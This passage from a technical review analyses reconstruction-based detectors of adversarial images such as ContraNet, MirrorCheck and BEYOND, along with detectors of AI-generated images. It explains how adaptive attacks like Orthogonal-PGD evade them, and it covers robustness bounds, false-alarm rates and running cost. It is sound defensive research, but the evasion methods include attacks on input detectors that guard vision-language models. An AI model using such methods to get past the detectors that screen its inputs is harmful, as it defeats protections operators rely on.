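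The tests in *MixDefense* were also too weak to support the argument. Yang and colleagues altered photographs of a stop sign, trying to make the generator's output resemble the photograph even when the generator was given a different label, such as "speed limit 30". They used the single-step FGSM attack with budgets from 0.01 to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The generator still produced the sign named by the label, even when they changed the encoding z directly, which a real attacker could not do. They concluded that a successful adaptive attack was "rather difficult, if not impossible".

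The *MixDefense* tests show that the generator follows its label closely, but not that the detector is secure. An attacker only needs the metric network to give the two images similar embeddings, even if they look different, and the tests did not attack that network. The tests also consist of a few pictures and do not measure robust accuracy.

### ContraNet under adaptive attack

A year later, Yang and colleagues did attack the metric. Their hardest test used Orthogonal-PGD, a 2021 method for evaluating detectors. Simpler adaptive attacks add the classifier's and the detector's objectives together and often over-optimize one of them. Orthogonal-PGD avoids this by either optimizing one objective at a time or removing the part of each step that would interfere with the other objective.

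The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the second variant. The figures for the four earlier detectors come from the paper that introduced the attack, so those detectors may not have been protecting the same classifier.

| Detector | Budget 0.01, 5% false positives | Budget 8/255, 5% false positives | Budget 8/255, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContraNet, all components attacked | 85.4% | 63.7% | 83.0% |
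| ContraNet, only the learned metric attacked | 79.3% | 38.1% | 77.9% |
| ContraNet with an adversarially trained classifier, only the metric attacked | 93.7% | 89.8% | 94.7% |
| Trapdoor | 0% | 0% | 8.0% |
| DLA | 62.6% | 0% | 28.2% |
| SID | 6.9% | 0% | 1.6% |
| SPAM | 1.2% | 0% | 38.0% |

ContraNet resisted this attack better than the earlier detectors, which all fell to 0% at the usual budget and false positive limit. But ContraNet's 38.1% means that 62% of the attacks succeeded. The last column looks better only because the detector is allowed to reject half of all clean images, which few operators would accept.

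The other variant of Orthogonal-PGD gave almost the same results, such as 38.2% instead of 38.1%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the nearly orthogonal gradients of the classifier and ContraNet, which they say also helps explain why it is hard to defeat both. The second claim is doubtful. Unrelated gradients in 3,072 dimensions would be nearly orthogonal anyway, and orthogonality means that a small step against the classifier barely changes the detector's score. Defeating both would be harder if the gradients pointed in opposite directions, although even with orthogonal gradients the two objectives compete for the same limited perturbation budget.

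An adaptive Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no fixed perturbation budget, was less successful, leaving robust accuracy between 55.3% and 56.4% whichever components it targeted. If nothing limited the perturbation, an attacker could in principle replace the photograph with a clean one from the target class, and ContraNet would usually accept it. A robust accuracy of 55% would then be due more to the attack's search getting stuck than to the detector's robustness.

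### Why attacking one component did more damage

To pass ContraNet, an image must satisfy the learned metric, SSIM and a discriminator that tests whether the reconstruction looks realistic. At 8/255, an attack on all three surprisingly did less damage than an attack on one, by more than 25 percentage points.

Attacking SSIM and the discriminator along with the metric gains the attacker little and makes the search harder, because those two checks reject few attacked images at small budgets. Suppose brightening a pixel would lower the metric's objective by 0.3 but raise SSIM's by 0.5. An attack on the sum of the two would darken the pixel, which is the wrong direction for the metric, even though SSIM would have accepted the image either way.

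The best target depends on the attack budget. In separate PGD tests, Yang and colleagues found that attacking the metric alone was most effective below a budget of 0.1. Above that, this attack stopped improving because the discriminator and SSIM began to reject the images. The attacker then had to target the discriminator too, and at still larger budgets SSIM as well. Fixed and learned measures therefore complement each other, but mainly at budgets where the change is already visible.

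In their capsule paper *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, Qin and colleagues similarly found that their attack worked best when it completely ignored one of the three checks, possibly because defeating that check conflicts with defeating the L2 threshold.

An image has to pass every check, so a perfect search would never do worse by considering them all. The gap between 63.7% and 38.1% is therefore due entirely to the quality of the search, and nothing suggests that the second attack was the best possible one. Both figures, which ContraNet's designers reported, are upper limits on its robust accuracy.

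The 89.8% for ContraNet with an adversarially trained classifier looks even less reliable. When Yang and colleagues tested the same combination with AutoAttack, which ignores the detector, robust accuracy was 85.0%. An attacker who knows about the detector could also run AutoAttack, so the adaptive result should be no higher than 85.0%. Unless the two tests counted images differently, the adaptive attack was too weak, and the true robust accuracy is 85.0% or lower.

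### Do the successful attacks still count as adversarial?

Yang and colleagues answer the attacks that get through with an argument they call "self-defeat". ContraNet's reconstruction always shows the class that the classifier assigned to the image. ContraNet accepts an image only if it resembles this reconstruction, so a successful attack must make the image look like the target class. If a picture of a horse now looks like a car, and the classifier labels it "car", it is arguably no longer an adversarial example.

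This reply depends on the learned metric measuring resemblance as a person would, which an attack on the metric calls into question. If a perturbation can move the embedding without changing what the image shows, the metric will rate two images as similar even though they look nothing alike. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors and concluded that properties researchers had believed intrinsic to adversarial examples were not.

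Yang and colleagues support the reply with attacked images that gradually take on features of the target class as the budget rises from 0.01 to 0.5. The example they single out, which comes to look like a cat, has a budget of 0.4, nearly 13 times the usual 8/255. At 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. Their attacks had a different target, but it would be surprising if most of the 62% that got past ContraNet had changed their content.

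The idea has better support in the capsule work. In 2018, Frosst and colleagues published images from attacks on three kinds of network, all with "trousers" as the target class. Only the images that fooled the capsule network looked like trousers. Qin and colleagues later found a similar pattern for house numbers. In a random sample of undetected attacks with the digit 0 as the target, many of the images that fooled the capsule network resembled a 0, but those that fooled the ordinary networks rarely did. Attacks on the capsule network also succeeded far more often between classes that look alike, such as shirts and T-shirts.

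*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (Qin et al.) tested whether undetected attacks look like the attacker's target class to people. Participants recruited online labeled 1,500 images of house numbers from SVHN, some clean and some attacked with a budget of 16/255, with five people labeling each image. When the attacker had no access to the capsule network's parameters and used a substitute network instead, people gave the target label to 69.7% of the undetected attacks, compared with 14.3% for an ordinary network. Attacks made with full access to the capsule network resembled the target less often.

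This is evidence that a detector can force some attackers to change what an image shows, but it concerns digits, where a few strokes separate one class from another. Qin and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, the undetected images did not reliably resemble the target class, though they were much harder to identify than clean ones. ContraNet's adaptive tests all used CIFAR-10, so until people have labelled the images that get past it at 8/255, it is safer to count those images as successful attacks.

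### Detectors of AI-generated images

Some detectors also use the distance between an image and its reconstruction to tell AI-generated images from photographs. A generative model usually reconstructs its own images more accurately than photographs, so a small distance suggests that the image is generated. Two studies from 2026 attacked such detectors.

In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested three reconstruction-based detectors of generated images. DIRE gives the pixel differences between an image and its reconstruction to a trained classifier, LaRE² does the same with errors in a compressed representation, and AEROBLADE applies a threshold to the LPIPS distance between the image and its reconstruction. For each of four image generators, the test set contained 5,000 photographs and 5,000 generated images. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector and a perturbation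 budget of 8/255 reduced accuracy to nearly 0% in every case.

An accuracy near zero means the attack worked in both directions. An attacker can pass off a generated image as a photograph by increasing the distance, which only requires disturbing the reconstruction. Making a photograph look generated requires reducing the distance, as evading ContraNet does. Imperceptible changes can therefore lower AEROBLADE's LPIPS score enough to cross the threshold. The gap to cross is smaller than with ContraNet, however, because AEROBLADE compares two images of the same scene.

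The attacks also worked on detectors the attacker knew nothing about. When Jiang and colleagues prepared images against one detector and tested them on another that used a different method and different training images, the second detector's accuracy was about 50%. On a balanced test set this is no better than guessing, and it typically happened because the detector gave every image the same label.

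*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* allows a more direct comparison of distances. It tests AEROBLADE and two related detectors, all based on LPIPS, on 300 generated images and 100 photographs. An attack that increased the LPIPS distance between an image and its reconstruction generally reduced the AUC to 0.5 or less at a budget of 3/255 or 4/255. An attack that increased the mean squared error instead was considerably weaker but still worked against most versions of the detectors. Those detectors don't measure squared error, so the attack must have worked by disturbing the reconstruction itself, and changing the distance formula would not remove that weakness.

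LPIPS was also highly sensitive to the perturbations. At 3/255, the attacked images were nearly identical to their originals by SSIM (about 0.96), but their LPIPS distance from them was 0.24 to 0.38. This sensitivity helps LPIPS detect adversarial noise, but it also lets an attacker shift the LPIPS score with a small change to the image.

One of the detectors has an optional second score, which measures how well a diffusion model can restore the image's compressed representation. The attack did not target this score, which became better at identifying the generated images as the perturbation grew. An attacker who knew about the score could presumably target it too.

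### Making the metric harder to fool

Training the metric on attacks against itself may help. In 2023, Ghazanfari and colleagues introduced R-LPIPS, a version of LPIPS trained on images altered to make the metric give wrong distances. ContraNet's comparison network was also trained on attacked images, but those attacks targeted the classifier rather than the comparison network.

Results for AI-generated images suggest that this kind of training works only if the reconstruction provides a strong enough signal. Jiang and colleagues trained DIRE on attacks against the whole detector, and its robust accuracy stayed at or near zero for all four generators. For LaRE² it was between 23% and 39% for three generators and 90% for the fourth. To explain the difference, they measured how much an attack changes the features φ that the detector extracts from an image:

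ρ = ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂ / ‖φ(x)‖₂

For DIRE, ρ averaged close to 0.9, so the change was almost as large as the signal. LaRE² had lower values. By this reasoning, a detector that relies on a faint residue would gain little from adversarial training, while one that compares different objects may gain more because its signal is larger.

Cleaning the images with a diffusion model before detection left accuracy near 50% in most settings. The cleaning removed the small errors that the detectors depend on, so even without an attack, accuracy fell to 62.8% for DIRE and 51.1% for LaRE².

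A second remedy is to limit the Lipschitz constant K. LipSim, a later metric from Ghazanfari and colleagues, uses a network whose structure keeps K at 1 or below, so an embedding never moves farther than the pixels do. The earlier guarantee for embedding distances lacked this limit.

The limit is too loose for the usual perturbation budget, though. Suppose again that the clean image and its reconstruction under the wrong label have embeddings 0.9 apart, and that the threshold is 0.6. The detector is certain to catch the attack only if the embeddings move by less than 0.3 in total. With K = 1, this requires a perturbation with an L2 length below 0.3, but the attacks Yuezhang and Wei measured at 8/255 had average lengths above 1. The guarantee also depends on a limit on how far the reconstruction moves, which a robust metric can't provide if the encoder and generator have no such limit.

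The randomised version of MirrorCheck instead keeps the attacker from knowing exactly which metric to fool. This should stop a perturbation that works on only one encoder, but an attacker can still look for one that works on most of the possible encoders. The transfer between detectors in *Fragile Reconstruction* suggests that such perturbations may be common.

Fares and colleagues ran an adaptive attack on MirrorCheck, but on only 10 image-target pairs. Even if all 10 attempts had failed, a true success rate of up to 26% would be consistent with the result at 95% confidence. Tramèr (2021) notes in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that defences based on randomness can be notoriously hard to evaluate.

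### A plausibility check from robust classification

Tramèr's main result lets us check claims about detectors without running a new attack. He proved that a detector robust to perturbations of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to perturbations of size ε/2, although no one could run that classifier in practice.

Suppose a detector is robust at 8/255 for some image x. It accepts x and labels it correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels every image within 8/255 of x. Now someone alters x by up to 4/255, which gives x̂. The new classifier works as follows:

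1. It runs the detector on x̂ and, if the detector accepts, returns the label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, it searches all images within 4/255 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label.

The search always succeeds, because x lies within 4/255 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. By the triangle inequality, any image the search finds is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from x. Every accepted image in that range has the right label, so the answer is correct. The triangle inequality is needed only for the distance that measures the attacker's changes, and the detector's own metric need not satisfy it. The same reasoning explains why an error-correcting code that can detect two errors can correct one.

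The second step is impractically slow for a real network because it would have to search an enormous number of images, but it needs no additional training data. Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power, so a detector that implies a slow classifier with record robustness deserves the same suspicion as a claim to have built a fast one.

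Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a slow detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an image whenever the classifier gives a different label to some other image within ε/2 of it. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees fit this equivalence closely. On CIFAR-10, one such classifier had a guaranteed robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and one such detector had 37% at 8/255.

Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors and found that the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. One detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75% against perturbations with an L2 length of up to 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a length of 1.45. The best existing classifier reached 30%. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that did not target them.

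To translate a detector's published figures, Tramèr uses the bound

robust share ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + classifier's error on clean images)

It gives the following figures when applied to ContraNet's results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 5% false positives. The error on clean images is 4.5% for the classifier and 14.7% for the adversarially trained one.

| Test | Robust accuracy | Implied classifier at 4/255 |
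|---|---|---|
| Detector-unaware PGD | 90.6% | at least 81% |
| Adaptive, all components attacked | 63.7% | at least 54% |
| Adaptive, only the metric attacked | 38.1% | at least 29% |
| Adaptive, only the metric attacked, with an adversarially trained classifier | 89.8% | at least 70% |

The adaptive tests confirmed that the first row does not measure robustness against all attacks. If it did, ContraNet would have set a new record in robust classification, because the best classifier trained without extra data in 2021 had a robust accuracy of about 79% at 4/255.

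The 89.8%, by contrast, does not imply a breakthrough. Although it is well above the 79%, it leaves out the clean images that the system mislabels or rejects, and including them lowers the guaranteed figure to about 70%. Using the 85.0% from AutoAttack instead gives about 65%. The figure also seems unexceptional by later standards. The best model of Bartoldson and colleagues classified 74% of images correctly under attack at 8/255, and a smaller attack budget can only make the task easier.

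Passing this check makes the result plausible but doesn't confirm it, because the true robust accuracy could be much lower. Much of the robustness also comes from the classifier, which on its own withstood 57.1% of the attacks in AutoAttack. With an ordinary classifier, which has almost no robustness of its own, robust accuracy was 38.1%, nearly all of it due to the learned metric.

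## What a learned metric costs to train, calibrate and run

L2 distance can be used as soon as the reconstructor works. A learned metric needs another round of training, which can't start until then because the metric learns from the reconstructor's output.

### Training

Yang and colleagues train eight networks for ContraNet. A detector that used L2 would need only the first four: the encoder, the generator and their two training discriminators. The other four are the discriminator used at test time and the three parts of the learned comparison. Changing the generator later would also change the reconstructions, so the networks trained on them would probably need retraining.

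Training also needs labels, because it uses reconstructions made with right and wrong labels. CIFAR-10 provides 50,000 labelled training images and GTSRB about 35,000. Whoever trained the classifier already has labels, but someone who downloaded a finished classifier may not. Switching to L2 would still require them, since a label-conditional generator needs labels too.

The number of possible reconstructions with a wrong label grows with the number of classes. Full ImageNet, with about 1.3 million training photographs and 1,000 classes, would allow about 1.3 billion, compared with 450,000 for CIFAR-10. A designer would have to train on a sample, which might contain few of the confusions that attackers can most easily cause.

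### Moving to new images

Yang and colleagues tested ContraNet on larger photographs from ImageNet classes that match the ten in CIFAR-10. They reused its CIFAR-10 encoder and generator but tuned the learned comparison for another 15 epochs (passes through the new training images). ContraNet caught about 87% of attacks, but they give no result without the extra tuning, so it is unclear how much it contributed.

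The generator therefore worked on new photographs of classes it had been trained on. The same would not hold for new classes, because its normalisation layers store a separate scale and offset for each class. A generator trained on CIFAR-10 has no scale or offset for "bicycle", and tuning the metric would not add them.

In a second test, Yang and colleagues added Belgian traffic signs to the German test set, and they do not mention tuning the metric further. Detection ranged from 95.5% to 97.1%. This is encouraging, although the German signs may account for much of the result.

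In both tests, the detector received images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, while the classifier received larger versions. Shrinking reduces the detector's work to about 4% of what a 256-by-256 version needs, but it can also erase the digit on a distant sign. It may also create a security problem, because some attacks exploit resizing to make an image look different once it is small. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that ContraNet can't detect such attacks, but say defenders can easily repair the resizing function.

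Pretrained embeddings avoid some of this work. *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes BEYOND, a detector that uses ready-made networks trained on unlabelled images and has no generator. It makes 50 altered copies of each input, for example by rotating it or changing its colours. It then checks whether the copies' embeddings are close to the input's by cosine similarity, and whether the copies receive the label that the classifier gave the input.

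At a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a 5% false positive limit, BEYOND caught 83–93% of attacks made without knowledge of the detector on CIFAR-10 and 61–90% on ImageNet, depending on the attack. Under an adaptive attack, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 13.8%, compared with 38.1% for ContraNet. BEYOND could handle ImageNet's 1,000 classes without a generator trained on them. But He and colleagues used a different pretrained network for each dataset and needed labelled images to train its final classification layer, so even this method took extra work to move to a new dataset.

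### Classes that look alike

If an attack makes a classifier mistake one breed of dog for another, ContraNet's generator redraws the dog as a similar dog. A metric that accepts slightly inaccurate reconstructions of clean images will probably accept this reconstruction too. Training can make the metric more sensitive to details such as ear shape, but that would cause more false alarms if the generator gets those details wrong even when the label is right.

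Yang and colleagues reply that confusing two breeds does little harm. They also argue that a class that needs protection should be easy to tell from the others, as a stop sign is. Otherwise the classifier might confuse it with another class even without an attack.

The reply works for dogs, but the harm from a wrong label depends on what a system does with it, and classes that look alike can call for very different actions. Drivers can easily tell a 30 sign from an 80, and the GTSRB classifier labels 98.9% of clean signs correctly, so these classes are distinguishable in the sense Yang and colleagues require. Yet their reconstructions may differ by only one digit. Medical diagnosis, where Yang and colleagues say errors could be catastrophic, may be harder still because a harmless growth and a dangerous one can look much the same.

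ContraNet detected 97.8% of PGD attacks on GTSRB at the 5% limit, but this average over 43 classes could hide much lower rates for some pairs of classes. If 5% of the attacks turned one speed limit into another, and the detector missed 40% of these but caught everything else, the overall rate would still be 98%. Any wrong label also counted as a success for the attacks in this test, whereas someone who wanted a 30 sign read as an 80 would care only about that pair. Detection rates for individual pairs of classes would show whether such weak spots exist.

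The test with ten broad ImageNet classes doesn't help, because merging the breeds removed the difficulty of telling them apart. An attack that changed the prediction from poodle to beagle would not count as a success, because the label would still be "dog". Designers can also merge classes in practice if confusions within a group are harmless.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

The practical effect of a 5% false positive rate depends on how many inputs are adversarial. Suppose a system receives 100,000 images, of which 100 are adversarial. With ContraNet's detection rate of 92.6% for PGD, it would catch about 93 of them. It would also flag 5% of the 99,900 clean images, or 4,995, so only 1.8% of the flagged images would be adversarial.

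In general, if π is the share of inputs that are adversarial, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates,

share of alarms that are real = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

The table applies this formula to ContraNet's PGD results on CIFAR-10 at both of the published limits.

| Adversarial inputs | Real alarms, 5% limit (92.6% detected) | Real alarms, 3% limit (83.6% detected) |
|---|---|---|
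| 1 in 10 | 67% | 76% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Tightening the limit on the false positive rate to 3% helps little when attacks are rare. If 1 in 1,000 inputs is an attack, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be real, even if the detector still caught as many attacks. Moving from 5% to 3% already lowers ContraNet's detection rate by nine percentage points, so it would probably miss many more attacks at 0.09%.

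The same calculation applies to fixed distances, but the threshold is harder to set for a learned metric because the designer needs clean images that were not used to train it. The metric has learned to score correct reconstructions of its training images as similar, so a threshold based on those images would probably be too low and cause extra false alarms later.

Strict false-positive limits also require many clean images. If 500 out of 10,000 clean images may exceed the threshold, chance makes that count uncertain by about 4% (one standard deviation, roughly the square root of the count). If only ten may exceed it, the uncertainty is about 30%.

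Even a well-measured threshold is reliable only if future images resemble the calibration set. Yang and colleagues found that the clean images ContraNet wrongly rejected tended to be corrupted and hard even for people to recognise. A dirty lens or fog could therefore produce many false alarms at once.

ContraNet lowers accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 95.5% to 92.0%, but the second figure counts the rejection of a mislabelled image as correct. If the detector rejects exactly 5% of clean images, it rejects about 4.2% of all clean images despite a correct label and 0.8% with a wrong one. A user would then receive a correct label for only about 91.3% of clean images, and the detector would reject about one in six of the clean images that the classifier mislabels.

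### Combining several tests

If ContraNet's three checks were independent and each wrongly rejected 5% of clean images, its rule that any single failure counts would reject a total of

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%

To keep the total at 5%, each check would have to run at

1 − 0.95^(1/3) ≈ 1.7%

Real checks are rarely independent, because an image that is hard to reconstruct may fail all of them. If all three rejected the same clean images, each could reject 5% and the total would still be 5%. A designer who doesn't know how much the checks overlap can divide the 5% limit by three, allowing each check about 1.67%. The total then cannot exceed 5% on the calibration images.

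However, dividing the limit equally is rarely best. At small perturbation budgets, ContraNet's learned comparison makes nearly all the detections, so lowering its share from almost 5% to 1.7% would lose many detections and gain few from the other checks. The main reason to reserve any of the limit for SSIM and the discriminator is that the learned comparison fails at larger perturbations.

Rejecting an image only when at least two of the three checks fail would allow each check a much higher false-positive rate. If the checks were independent, each could wrongly reject about 13.5% of clean images while the total stayed at 5%. But this rule would work poorly for ContraNet, because a faint attack that only the learned comparison detected would be accepted.

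MirrorCheck needs no training, but Fares and colleagues recommend setting its threshold for the particular text-to-image model and image encoders in use, and the randomised version changes these for every image. With four text-to-image models and ten encoders, used five at a time, there are 4 × 252 = 1,008 combinations, and their typical similarity scores can differ. Rather than setting a threshold for each one, it would be easier to measure the average and spread of scores on clean images for each of the 40 model-encoder pairs, then put all the scores on a common scale before averaging them.

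### Running cost

Most of ContraNet's computation goes into making the reconstruction. The table gives Yang and colleagues' figures for a CIFAR-10 image. Parameters are the learned numbers the system has to store.

| Component | Parameters (millions) | Operations per image (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Generator | 9.42 | 3.83 |
| Learned comparison | 5.82 | 0.18 |
| Discriminator | 2.41 | 0.62 |
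| Sum | 18.64 | 4.65 |

The generator accounts for 82% of the operations and the learned comparison for 4%. (The ContraNet paper gives the total number of parameters as 10.35 million, which doesn't match its own list. The components of the earlier version, which Yang and colleagues described in *MixDefense*, add up to exactly 10.35 million, so the old total was probably left in by mistake.)

L2 needs about 9,000 operations for an image of this size, about 20,000 times fewer than the learned comparison. But replacing the learned comparison with L2 would cut ContraNet's total operations by less than 4%. Saving computation is therefore a weak reason to choose a fixed distance, unless that distance also works with a smaller generator. Averaging over ten reconstructions, one way to improve a fixed distance, would take about 38 billion operations with a generator of this size.

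The complete ContraNet detector needs about 17 times as many operations as the classifier it protects, a DenseNet169 for CIFAR-10 that uses 0.27 billion. Yang and colleagues consider this acceptable because attack-resistant classifiers can be much larger, and one that they tested uses 38.8 billion. Adding ContraNet to a small classifier would still multiply the computation required.

Operation counts can also be a poor guide to speed. In a comparison by He and colleagues, LNG, a detector that relates each input to a stored set of reference images, needed 0.28 billion operations but took 9.22 seconds, while BEYOND needed 0.715 billion and took 1.12 seconds. A robust classifier with 38.8 billion operations took only 1.21 seconds. BEYOND's count probably covers a single pass through its network, although the detector has to process the input and 50 copies of it.

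Pretrained encoders can be fast. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 5.88 milliseconds per image on an A100 data-centre graphics processor for a baseline that uses only the model's confidence in its most likely class. The paper's full detector runs the image encoder four times, on the original and three slightly altered versions. If these passes ran one after another and accounted for most of the running time, the detector would take roughly 24 milliseconds per image.

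MirrorCheck is far slower. Fares and colleagues report about 15 seconds per image on an RTX A6000, a workstation graphics processor. Describing the image takes 0.2 seconds, generating the new one takes 5 seconds and calculating the similarity takes 10 seconds. The last figure is surprisingly high, since an encoder can process an image quickly. It may include loading the encoders into memory or altering their weights, work that a permanently running system might not have to repeat in full.

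They also say that drawing the picture in 10 steps instead of 50 cuts the total to 1.2 seconds. Fewer steps should reduce the drawing time from 5 seconds to about 1, and the description takes another 0.2, so the 1.2 seconds seems to leave out the similarity calculation. If that still took 10 seconds, the total would be 11.2.

In *VLMSHIELD*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that MirrorCheck took 3.19 seconds, while their own detector, a small network trained on CLIP embeddings, took 0.34 seconds. MirrorCheck would add about 40% to the waiting time with LLaVA, which took 8.02 seconds on average to generate an answer, and about 83% with Qwen2.5-VL, which took 3.86 seconds. MirrorCheck also wrongly rejected between 8% and 11% of harmless inputs.

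But these measurements may not describe the same method. Qi and colleagues say that MirrorCheck compares an image with a denoised copy, whereas Fares and colleagues use a text-to-image model to generate a new image from the protected model's description. Detection time and the share of harmless inputs accepted are also identical to two decimal places for LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, which would be surprising if the detector depended on each model's own descriptions. The 3.19-second figure is therefore weak evidence that MirrorCheck runs five times as fast as its designers reported.

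### Explaining an alarm

Someone who reviews an alarm needs to know why the detector raised it. With a label-conditional generator, the reconstruction partly explains the alarm, whichever distance the detector uses. For example, a reviewer who sees a stop sign next to a generated speed-limit sign can understand the problem immediately. MirrorCheck also provides a written description to compare with the image.

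A pixel-based score is easier to explain than a learned one. Squared L2 distance is a sum over colour values, so a reviewer can see exactly how much each part of the image contributed. In the earlier example of a changed digit, the digit accounts for 9.0 of a total of 39.7, or 23%, and general reconstruction error accounts for the rest. A learned metric might respond mainly to the digit, but it outputs only a distance or a probability, which doesn't show which part of the image was responsible. LPIPS is a partial exception among pretrained metrics, because it adds up differences at separate positions and can show where they are largest.

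The table compares the three kinds of measure. It leaves out the reconstructor, which all three need when they compare an input with its reconstruction.

| | Fixed pixel distances | Pretrained embeddings | Purpose-trained metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | None; clean images to set the threshold | None for the encoder if used as it is; clean images for the threshold, and attacked ones in some designs | Labelled images and their reconstructions, sometimes attacked images; separate clean images for the threshold |
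| Compute | Negligible: about 9,000 operations for L2 on a CIFAR-10 image | One or more encoder passes for each image compared; often milliseconds, but more with several encoders | 0.18 billion operations per image in ContraNet, plus the cost of training |
| Transfer to new data | The formula stays the same, but the threshold needs resetting | Often possible without retraining, but the best encoder and threshold vary | Further tuning for new photographs; new classes also require a retrained generator |
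| Explaining an alarm | Easy to trace to pixels, though many of the differences may be irrelevant | Difficult from the score alone; LPIPS can show where images differ | Difficult from the score alone; the reviewer has to rely on the reconstruction |
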